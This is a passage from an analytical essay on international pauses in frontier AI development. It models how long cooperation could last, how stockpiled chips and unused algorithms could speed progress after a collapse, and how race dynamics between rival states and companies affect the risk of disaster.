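window = 12 × log2[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12)]

Suppose a 12-month lead is decisive and the breakout comes after one year, so Δ and d are both 12. Then (2^(12/12) − 1) / 2^(12/12) = 0.5, and the window is 12 × log2(1.5) ≈ 7.02 months.

The time shortens because, when capacity grows exponentially, the progress made over a period is proportional to the rise in capacity during it. At the start of the pause, a country needs capacity to rise from 1 to 2 to gain a decisive lead, which takes 12 months. A year later it needs a rise from 2 to 3, which takes 7.02 months. After two years it needs a rise from 4 to 5, which takes 3.86 months.

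A window of 7.02 months is just above the critical value of 6.89 months, and cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could never begin.

The leader in the baseline might cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank by the same formula as compute grew, it would be the tighter limit, and cooperation would again end at month 12.4.

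### How slower chip growth changes the clock

In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, faster than the world's chip stock, which has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. Compute has grown 8.9-fold by month 18.9. If a lead of 12 months is decisive, cooperation between equals ends after compute has grown 4.2-fold. The table shows how long a stock would take to reach these multiples at other rates of growth. It assumes that each country's compute grows in line with the world's stock and, in the rows for frozen production, that yearly output stays at two thirds of the initial stock.

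| How the stock grows | Years to reach 8.9 times its starting size | Years to reach 4.2 times its starting size |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every six months, as Gan assumes | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.6-fold a year | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Twofold a year, the fastest rate in Plan A after 2033 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1.26-fold a year, the slowest rate in Plan A after 2033 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Production frozen, no wear | 11.8 | 4.8 |
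| Production frozen, 20% wear | Never | Never |

On these figures, if chip production were frozen at a constant rate and chips wore out as usual, the stock would level off at 3.3 times its starting size, and the time to answer a breach would stop shrinking. Even without wear, a leader and a follower would have more than a decade.

The dates are rough because they keep Gan's other numbers unchanged. A slowly growing stock would also grow less during the breakout itself, which would lengthen the window further. But if the catch-up time still had to be 12 months at the start, the simplified formula would give thresholds of about 7 and 3 instead of 8.9 and 4.2, and even a freeze with wear would close the window between equals after about nine years.

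Plan A halts its most advanced AI from 2035 to 2040. At the plan's slowest rate of chip growth, the window would stay open for roughly the whole halt, but at the fastest it would close after two or three years. The figures for equals may be the better guide, because the plan lets China nearly catch up in working compute. They are still rough, since Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's halt.

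Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects under Plan A. This is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but once they halt, the covert project only needs enough time to reach a fixed target.

### How far to trust the dates

The claim that the window shrinks is much better supported than any particular date, because it holds whenever extra compute speeds up research and the rival stands still. Doubling the 18-month period of full-speed development to 36 months and refitting the model moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

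But the dates also depend on the payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The price of monitoring is just as uncertain, and doubling it rules out an agreement. According to Plan A's own assessment, which Friedman cites in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, many of the verification systems the plan needs don't exist yet, so nobody can price them with any confidence.

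The physical side of the model is also poorly supported. Gan takes the six-month lag, 12-month catch-up time and 18-month period of full-speed development from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members chose them by judgement. Nobody has measured the 81% share for diffusion, which is the value that makes the model fit those numbers.

The risk of catastrophe may be the most troubling assumption. The risk if both countries race is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's own simulation, which uses the AI Futures Project's estimates. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to join it believable, but cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. At a much lower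 risk of 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost at once. The month 18.9 result therefore depends on Gan's choice of a middling risk.

It is also unclear what a country would gain by breaking out. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The leader still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. A breakout in the baseline is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack or to coerce its rival.

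Gan also assumes that the secret programme can use the follower's full research compute. A country hiding from inspectors would probably have far less. If it could secretly use only a tenth of that compute, the catch-up time under the simplified formula would fall from about 20 months at the start of the pause to 11 months after two years, which is still well above 6.89 months. Gan's shorter times fit a breakout that inspectors can't see at all, or an open one that the rival is slow to answer.

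Better algorithms could shorten the window without any new chips. Gan assumes that capability research stops completely during the pause, but a real agreement might not stop it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined American and Chinese officials sitting in each other's laboratories when one laboratory discovers an extremely efficient method. Both governments would then know how to build superintelligence, and each could do so in secret. The commenter suggested that the deal might hold only if each government feared the technology enough to refrain on its own.

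Even if all of Gan's assumptions are right, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed before month 18.9. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. The monitoring in the game makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the parties would need a discovery rate of about 0.19 per month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times the rate either would pay for.

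### The chance of collapse

An agreement can also fail for reasons unrelated to chips. According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15%.

The 48% figure comes from Friedman's account. The AI Futures Project's announcement gives no probability of collapse. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* quotes the authors on the danger but gives no percentage. They say that even a well-implemented version of a rival plan to halt progress altogether "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", and they point out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. Since they expect the race to resume eventually, they would prefer it to do so early and under good conditions.

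If the risk were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year, or 28% over a five-year halt. Gan's model suggests that the risk would be lower at first and rise as chips accumulated, unless monitoring became cheaper or the agreement more valuable. A government that expected the agreement to become unworkable in month 19 might also decide to leave in month 18, before its rival did. Gan examines each review date separately and does not model this.

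Friedman's main objection to Plan A is political. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken the rules, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's model covers part of this problem by requiring that each country gain enough from the agreement to pay for monitoring, but it holds those gains fixed throughout the pause. Small changes in relative power could matter a lot. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

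## How fast AI could advance once the limit is gone

If an agreement collapses after several years, developers may have many times more chips than when it began. They might use them to make up the lost progress within months. Or the chips might not make up for the missing years of practice and research, and developers would carry on from where they stopped.

### Resuming and catching up

AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what follows a pause. Suppose the pause lasts from 2030 to 2033. In the resume model, progress restarts in 2033 at its old rate and stays three years behind, so AI in 2036 is only as capable as it would have been in 2033 without the pause. In the catch-up model, developers jump in 2033 to the level they would have reached without the pause, making three years of progress almost at once.

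Under the catch-up model, the pause still provides three years, but safety researchers and the public get hardly any time with the intermediate AI systems. AI Impacts considers time most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have stronger systems to study and a clearer idea of the problem.

AI Impacts proposes a thought experiment for judging which model of AI progress is more accurate. Suppose somebody had trained an AI system in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If the system had been nearly as good as GPT-4, that would suggest progress comes mostly from compute, and a developer with a large stockpile could catch up quickly. If it had been much worse, the developer would also need everything the field learned in between.

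*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would have performed roughly as well as one trained in 2022 with about a fortieth as much. Progress therefore depends heavily on both algorithms and chips.

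The same rate can be used to estimate how much progress developers could recover after a pause. Effective compute is the quantity of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them. Over three years without a pause, the chip stock would triple annually to 27 times its original size and algorithms would become 17 times as efficient, so effective compute would grow by a factor of about 450. The table shows what share of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would be available on the day a three-year pause ended.

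| What happens during the pause | Growth in effective compute | Share of lost progress available at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as before | 450-fold | 100% |
| Chip production is frozen, algorithms advance as before | 50-fold | 64% |
| Chips advance as before, algorithm research stops | 27-fold | 54% |
| Chip production is frozen, algorithm research stops | 3-fold | 18% |

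If a treaty froze only one of the two, developers could still recover more than half of the lost progress. This estimate is crude, because the 700-fold figure comes from small models and some methods help more at larger scales. It also assumes that developers could use all their chips well immediately.

A developer that jumped straight to a training run far larger than any before it might waste much of the compute. AI Impacts describes two extremes, in which the extra compute either converts fully into a better model or adds almost nothing beyond the largest size anyone has tried, and thinks the truth is somewhere in between. But inexperience seems more likely to delay a developer than to hold it back permanently. A developer with a million chips can do the missing intermediate runs in days and then spend some weeks or months fixing what went wrong.

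Money and people could take longer to come back. Better models bring in money and researchers, which help developers build better models, and a pause weakens this loop. Developers also miss out on better AI research tools and new user data. For these reasons, AI Impacts considers a full catch-up less realistic. How much developers lose depends on the treaty. If they could still sell access to existing models, they would keep their customers and could afford to keep many of their researchers. A treaty that also restricted research would break up those teams, and rebuilding them might take years.

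### The search for overhang in other technologies

Historical cases might show which model is more accurate. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, halted a technology while its most important input kept improving. If overhang is common, such a technology should grow unusually fast after the halt and return to its old trend.

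The author searched 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, which mostly track the cost and output of technologies, and 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. This involved several hundred graphs, but the author found no good example.

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Meanwhile, engines kept improving, and aircraft makers developed the jet engine. In 1963 a jet-propelled car broke the record for the first time, and the record then rose very quickly for two years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* estimates that the rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year at about that time. Even so, the record didn't quite return to its pre-war trend, and progress soon paused again.

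Strong demand for better AI wouldn't make progress smoother under a treaty, because developers who badly wanted to use their new chips would still have to wait for the limit to end, and would then all start at once. The land speed record had no such limit, but few people cared much about it, and the most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. AI Impacts suggests that in a more important field somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

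For technical reasons, progress in optical cables paused and then rapidly returned to the trend, which looks just like overhang on a graph. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three design changes at once, while most other generations needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever physicists invented a new design to replace one that had reached its limits.

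Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was a real legal pause, and industry in general improved a great deal during it. The author couldn't find good data on alcohol production costs before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended than before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

AI Impacts also considers nuclear power, where stricter safety rules reversed a fall in construction costs in the 1960s. Advocates say looser rules might make plants ten times cheaper to build, returning costs to their 1960s level. Nobody expects costs to drop to where the 1963–1966 trend would have taken them by now, which would make plants about a million times cheaper.

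The post gives some reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talent. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input improves more slowly too.

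These explanations fit AI less well now than they may have in 2023, when AI Impacts did its search. Developers now have large revenues, so they depend less on investors' hopes. A treaty between rivals can also collapse much faster than a domestic regulation, because one government can leave without persuading the others.

The negative result is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because most of the technologies never went through an external pause and couldn't have shown overhang even if it always follows one. Perhaps two or three cases test for overhang. One shows partial catch-up, and another lacks the necessary data.

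A reader of AI Impacts further objected that the main obstacle in many technologies is research into the technology itself, so pausing that research leaves nothing to catch up with. In AI, the main obstacle may be compute, which the reader expects to keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses the most advanced models. This is a good reason not to rely on the other cases, although chips would improve more slowly if a long pause cut demand for them.

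### Whether stored chips would speed up an intelligence explosion

The worst outcome discussed so far is a jump to the level AI would have reached anyway, but Forethought warns that the world could end up worse off than if it had never paused. If AI systems can do AI research by the time the agreement fails, extra chips can run more automated researchers. These researchers produce better AI systems, which do better research. This feedback loop may cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less, and a larger chip stock would make it faster.

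Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Under Plan A, the stock grows about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. Two tenfold increases give 5 × 5 = 25 times the speed, and four give 5⁴ = 625, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year would take a couple of weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

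The estimate amounts to a power law:

speed = compute^0.7

The power is 0.7 because 10^0.7 is about 5. It is an elasticity, meaning that 1% more compute makes research about 0.7% faster. Forethought doesn't explain how it reached the estimate. For comparison, Li Gan's model of how long cooperation can last assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, which is a power of 0.5.

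The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take under each assumption.

| Growth in compute | What would produce it | Duration with a power of 0.7 | Duration with a power of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Three years of frozen chip production | 169 days | 211 days |
| 27-fold | Three years in which the stock triples annually | 36 days | 70 days |
| 100-fold | Plan A by 2033 | 15 days | 37 days |
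| 10,000-fold | Plan A by 2040 | 14 hours | 4 days |

The choice of power matters more as the stock grows. It changes the duration by a quarter at 3-fold growth, but by a factor of six at 10,000-fold. Uncertainty about the stock matters about as much. Under Plan A's growth rates, the stock could grow between 2,500-fold and 40,000-fold by 2040. With a power of 0.7, the duration would then range from about 37 hours down to about 5 hours, a factor of about seven.

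### Where the power comes from

A standard economic model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, shows what the power represents:

yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and L is the amount of research labour. The power λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make ten times the progress. In practice they duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably lower. The power β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

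Suppose AI systems do all the research. Then L is roughly the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which is the quantity of compute, C, multiplied by A. Substituting C × A for L and dividing by A gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Extra chips multiply the growth rate by C^λ at every stage, so they shorten the whole explosion by the same factor. In this model, the exponent in the AI Futures Project's estimate is λ.

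Under this formula, research speeds itself up if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as A rises, even with a fixed number of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition with a single number, r, which here equals λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. The paper's central estimates of r, based on past AI progress in three subfields, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress after full automation would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

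These estimates give little indication of how much a stockpile would help, because an r of 1.2 fits a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.58 as well as it fits a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.42. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore treat the diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter.

Those returns probably diminish further as the number of researchers grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. With 10,000 times the compute, the number would be in the tens of billions, more than the human population. A power of 0.7 would mean that the last tenfold increase helped as much as the first, but nobody has data on research teams near that size.

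There might also be no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the effect has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. If it stayed below 15%, a stockpile would still make research faster, but the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining.

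### Compute for experiments

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a dispute over whether this need would prevent a fast intelligence explosion. Supporters of a fast explosion argue that smarter researchers use the same chips more efficiently, and point out that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. Sceptics answer that finding those algorithms required experiments, which need compute.

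*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute. In the baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips for experiments. In an alternative model, which accounts for experiments growing along with the leading models, labour can hardly replace compute. Both results rest on limited data about research compute and wages.

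Chan and colleagues also consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small runs and may get better at it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model but leaves the role of experimental compute to future research.

A stockpile is more dangerous if a shortage of compute for experiments is what prevents an intelligence explosion today. A developer with 100 times the chips would have 100 times the compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Forethought gives this as the case where pausing while hardware keeps growing could do the most harm, because the pause might cause a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

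The power would then depend on how the developer used its chips. If it trained models 100 times larger and every useful experiment had to grow in proportion, it could run no more experiments than before. The larger run would produce a better model, but research would be no faster, so the power would be close to zero. If the developer kept its models at their old size, it could run 100 times as many experiments, and a power of 0.5 or 0.7 would remain plausible.

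### Time that chips cannot shorten

Readers of the Forethought post objected that some steps take a certain amount of time no matter how many chips are available. One reader wrote that if an attempt takes a week to produce a result, researchers have to wait the week. To fit a year of progress into a day, they would have to find ways around almost every such delay at once, with no time to test the workarounds.

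Even a small unavoidable delay matters when everything else becomes much faster. The next table is again based on the assumptions of a one-year explosion and a power of 0.7, but extra compute now speeds up only part of the work.

| Share of the year that extra chips cannot shorten | Duration with 100 times the compute | Duration with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
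| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

If 10% of the work can't go faster, the first hundredfold increase in compute shortens the explosion from a year to 50 days, but the second shortens it by only about 13 more days. The exponent relating speed to compute falls from about 0.43 over the first increase to about 0.06 over the second. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure in particular. It is less reassuring about the period up to 2033, because even 50 days would leave governments very little time to react.

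Training runs are the most obvious source of delay. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more, so four in a row would take at least a year. But extra chips can shorten a run of a given size. With 100 times as many chips, a three-month run would take about a day if the chips worked together perfectly. Developers might also improve one model repeatedly instead of training each successor from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go, and they found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research back.

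Another of Forethought's readers argued that retraining would remain the main obstacle. Today's models can produce ideas very quickly, but the reader thinks they learn really new skills only through further training, which is much slower. Research that depends on new skills would therefore speed up little, even if the models produced 100 times as many ideas. This would change if models could learn such skills while they work, which the reader describes as an unsolved problem.

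### Data and work that only humans can do

Chips can't always produce the data AI systems learn from. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, so more compute directly produces more data. AI research has the same advantage, because a program can often test a change quickly. In biology and other fields that need physical experiments, feedback is slower and more expensive.

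The power could therefore be high for AI research and low for skills that depend on the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems might become much better at raising benchmark results in AI research without improving as much at most other valuable work. A stockpile might then produce very rapid progress in coding and mathematics, and perhaps in hacking, while medicine advanced much more slowly.

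Work that only humans can do would hold research back in the same way as a fixed delay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which only people can do. Extra chips speed up the automated tasks, but people would soon become the bottleneck. The share of human tasks shrinks as AI improves. Chan and colleagues report that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome this bottleneck, but nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate.

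These findings support a power of around 0.5 to 0.7 as a working assumption for the first tenfold increase in compute, provided AI does nearly all the research. For a 100-fold increase, the estimate also depends on there being few unavoidable delays. For a 10,000-fold increase, it is little more than an illustration, because the power would stay constant over that range only if none of these constraints took effect.

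### Techniques that developers know but may not use

During a pause, unused methods can accumulate along with chips, because researchers may discover better methods that the agreement forbids them to use. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a party that broke the deal could apply all the banned methods almost at once.

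It could do this much faster than it could install new chips. A new algorithm is information, which anyone can quickly copy to every data centre they control. Chan and colleagues write that developers can use new software in further research almost immediately, whereas new hardware typically depends on years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives the absence of manufacturing limits as a reason software progress could be especially rapid.

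Some methods would still take longer to apply than others. A better way of organising existing models into a team might work the same day, while a new model design needs a training run, which can take a month even on a million H100-equivalents. Developers would also have tested the new methods only in small runs, and some would fail at full size. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become possible or worthwhile only at larger scales, so a limit on training would probably slow their discovery.

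In the innovation model above, stored chips would speed up research throughout an explosion, while stored methods would mainly move its starting point forward, because the easiest discoveries would already have been made. At the recent rate of progress, three years of stored methods would multiply efficiency by 17. If λ is 0.7 and r is between 1.2 and 1.9, research would begin at only about 1.4 to 2.6 times its earlier pace, but with algorithms three years further along.

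Unused methods would also reduce the number of chips needed for a breakout. With algorithms 17 times more efficient, a site the size of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which has about 60,000 H100-equivalents, could do training that would have needed about a million when the pause began.

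## How the division of chips changes the race

A larger chip stock speeds up whatever race follows the end of an agreement. But the danger also depends on how many parties can enter that race and how far apart they start. A training limit can change both, because it stops the leader from increasing its training compute while others buy enough chips to reach the same limit.

### How a cap uses up the leader's margin

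Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and a year ahead of company C when a treaty forbids anything better than A's current models. B reaches the limit after six months and C after a year, and from then on all three have equally good models. AI Impacts calls this burning the leading labs' lead time and considers it a drawback of capping training compute, in addition to any overhang.

When the limit ends, A regains its lead under the catch-up model of AI progress but not under the resume model. A's chips matter here because the cap closes the gap between the companies' AI systems but not the one between their chip stocks, so A could come out of the pause with the same AI systems as B and ten times the hardware.

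The lower the cap, the more parties can reach it. The MIRI draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size takes about 290 H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, those chips cost about $9 million, which a university could raise. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes a thousand times as many chips, which cost about $9 billion. A strict cap therefore lets many more parties catch up, although their models will be weaker when the cap ends.

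As the total stock of chips grows, more parties could race after a pause, even if nobody's share changes. To finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month, a party needs around 1 million H100-equivalents. If every party's stock triples each year, a party that starts a three-year pause with only 37,000 will have 1 million by the end. Huawei's data centre in Horinger already holds more than 37,000. If production is frozen, so that stocks only triple over the three years, a party needs to start with about 330,000.

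A cap that binds only one country would put that country's companies at a disadvantage. AI Impacts warns that very strict American rules could quickly make American laboratories irrelevant unless the rules applied worldwide. A treaty that includes both the United States and China avoids most of this problem, but the country that was ahead still gives up more of its advantage.

### A model of racing and safety

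*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of why a small margin might be dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

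A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e) × s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

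s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n for n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1.

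The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a narrow spread of capability (µ = 0.5) and a wide one (µ = 4), with e = 1 in both cases. The advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions is twice the largest possible difference in capability in the narrow case, and a quarter of it in the wide case.

| Spread of capability | Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
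|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Narrow | 5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Wide | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Wide | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every case shown, except when the spread is very wide and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 2.1% to 1.6% at µ = 8. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

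Reducing enmity to 0.5 in a narrow race between two teams that know each other's capabilities also lowers the risk from 83% to 67%. That is below the 78% risk when each team knows only its own capability, so knowing each other's capabilities can sometimes reduce the risk.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't predict anything about real laboratories. A single number, µ, sets both how far apart the teams are likely to be and how much capability matters compared with haste. The model also doesn't include chips, so the idea that a treaty evening out chip stocks would move the world from the wide rows towards the narrow ones is an inference. That inference is reasonable only if chips account for much of the difference in capability.

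### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. They model two states, each with a performance k (its capability minus its safety), and the probability that state 1 wins is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

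More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities. They can both relax if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners if they learn that they are close. For the main values that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness, m, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

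Four historical cases, including the missile and space races, illustrate the model. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The space race shows the opposite problem. Washington learned publicly that its rival was slightly ahead when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and it immediately sped up its satellite programme, which had been a low priority. However, the four cases were picked to fit the model, so they can't test it, and the space race probably wasn't very dangerous.

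A register of declared chips would be open information of this kind, so it might prevent a mistake like the one about Soviet missiles. But if the agreement collapsed, nearly equal rivals would also know from the register how close they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably regard a race as more decisive when they expect faster progress. If so, closeness would be more dangerous when a large stock of chips led states to expect very fast progress. This too is an inference from a model that does not include chips. The danger is not a reason to forgo a register, since the parties can hardly enforce an agreement without one.

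The risk of disaster also depends on the number of risky attempts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger, total risk rises. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the loser is likely to be more careless. A race after an agreement collapses would probably resemble this version, because several parties might run dangerous systems before anyone had won.

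A narrow gap between rivals can be safer than a wide one. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a model by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country behind isn't very capable, that country doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A bitter rival that is far behind may gamble anyway, presumably because it has little to lose. So a judgement about whether a large American lead would be safe depends partly on how hostile one thinks the two governments are.

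### Turning a chip advantage into time

Neither race model gives a lead in months, but we can roughly calculate one if we assume that research speed grows with the number of chips raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.7, as in the estimates of how fast AI could advance after a collapse. Suppose two countries start with identical models and methods, and the leader would need a year to complete an intelligence explosion with the chips it has today. The table shows how much later the second country would finish for different ratios of chips. The present ratio between the United States and China is roughly 7 to 1, and the ratio of working chips under Plan A in 2040 is 1.75 to 1.

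| Leader's chips for each chip of the second country | Margin with today's stocks | Margin if both stocks grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 to 35 months | 6 to 9 weeks |
| 1.75 | 4 to 6 months | 7 to 12 days |

The leader could spend two weeks on safety tests and stay ahead in every case except the last. On these assumptions, growth of the stock threatens the leader's margin more than a narrower ratio does. A hundredfold larger stock shortens the margin 10- to 25-fold, while narrowing the ratio shortens it about five- or sixfold.

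The margins in the table are probably too long, because the second country could copy the leader's methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites estimates that American models were only several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, despite the large difference in chips. The calculation also assumes that each country puts all its chips into one project. In addition, some delays don't shrink when chips are added.

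### Reasons to move first

Waiting would be much riskier if a breakout took weeks rather than years, because a party would have less time to watch its rivals and respond. Forethought expects that during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries will gather enough compute and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. It warns that a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. A party that fears this is tempted to break out itself, even if it would rather nobody did.

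Suppose, using invented numbers, that a party values the agreement's survival at 10, breaking out first at 6, and losing to a rival's breakout at 0. Breaking out now is worth 6, and waiting is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that no rival breaks out. Waiting is therefore better if the party puts the chance of a rival's breakout below 40%.

If the party gives each rival an independent 5% chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one rival and 19% with four. With ten rivals it passes 40%, and the party should move. At 10% each, five rivals are enough to pass 40%. The rivals are presumably making the same calculation, so a new contender can make each party more nervous about all the others, even those that haven't changed their plans.

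Companies may not count as separate contenders if governments control them well. Under Plan A, each government regulates its own developers, and the other governments can check the results. A large number of contenders is therefore most worrying where governments are weak or complicit, or where several governments have caught up. But even two contenders can make an agreement unworkable. In Gan's model, this happens from the start if the follower has as much compute as the leader and monitoring is at its baseline price.

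Punishing a breakout also gets harder with more countries. Plan A relies on the United States and China each being able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought asks where Europe would put its data centres if it caught up. If some were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop a European breakout without China's help. China and Europe could even break out together, and the United States could not stop them.

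### Whether China should be allowed to catch up

Plan A deliberately narrows the gap between competitors so that several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. It aims to prevent a few chief executives, or one president, from controlling AI systems that can do nearly all work. If developers publish their methods and no one is allowed to race ahead, those behind catch up on their own.

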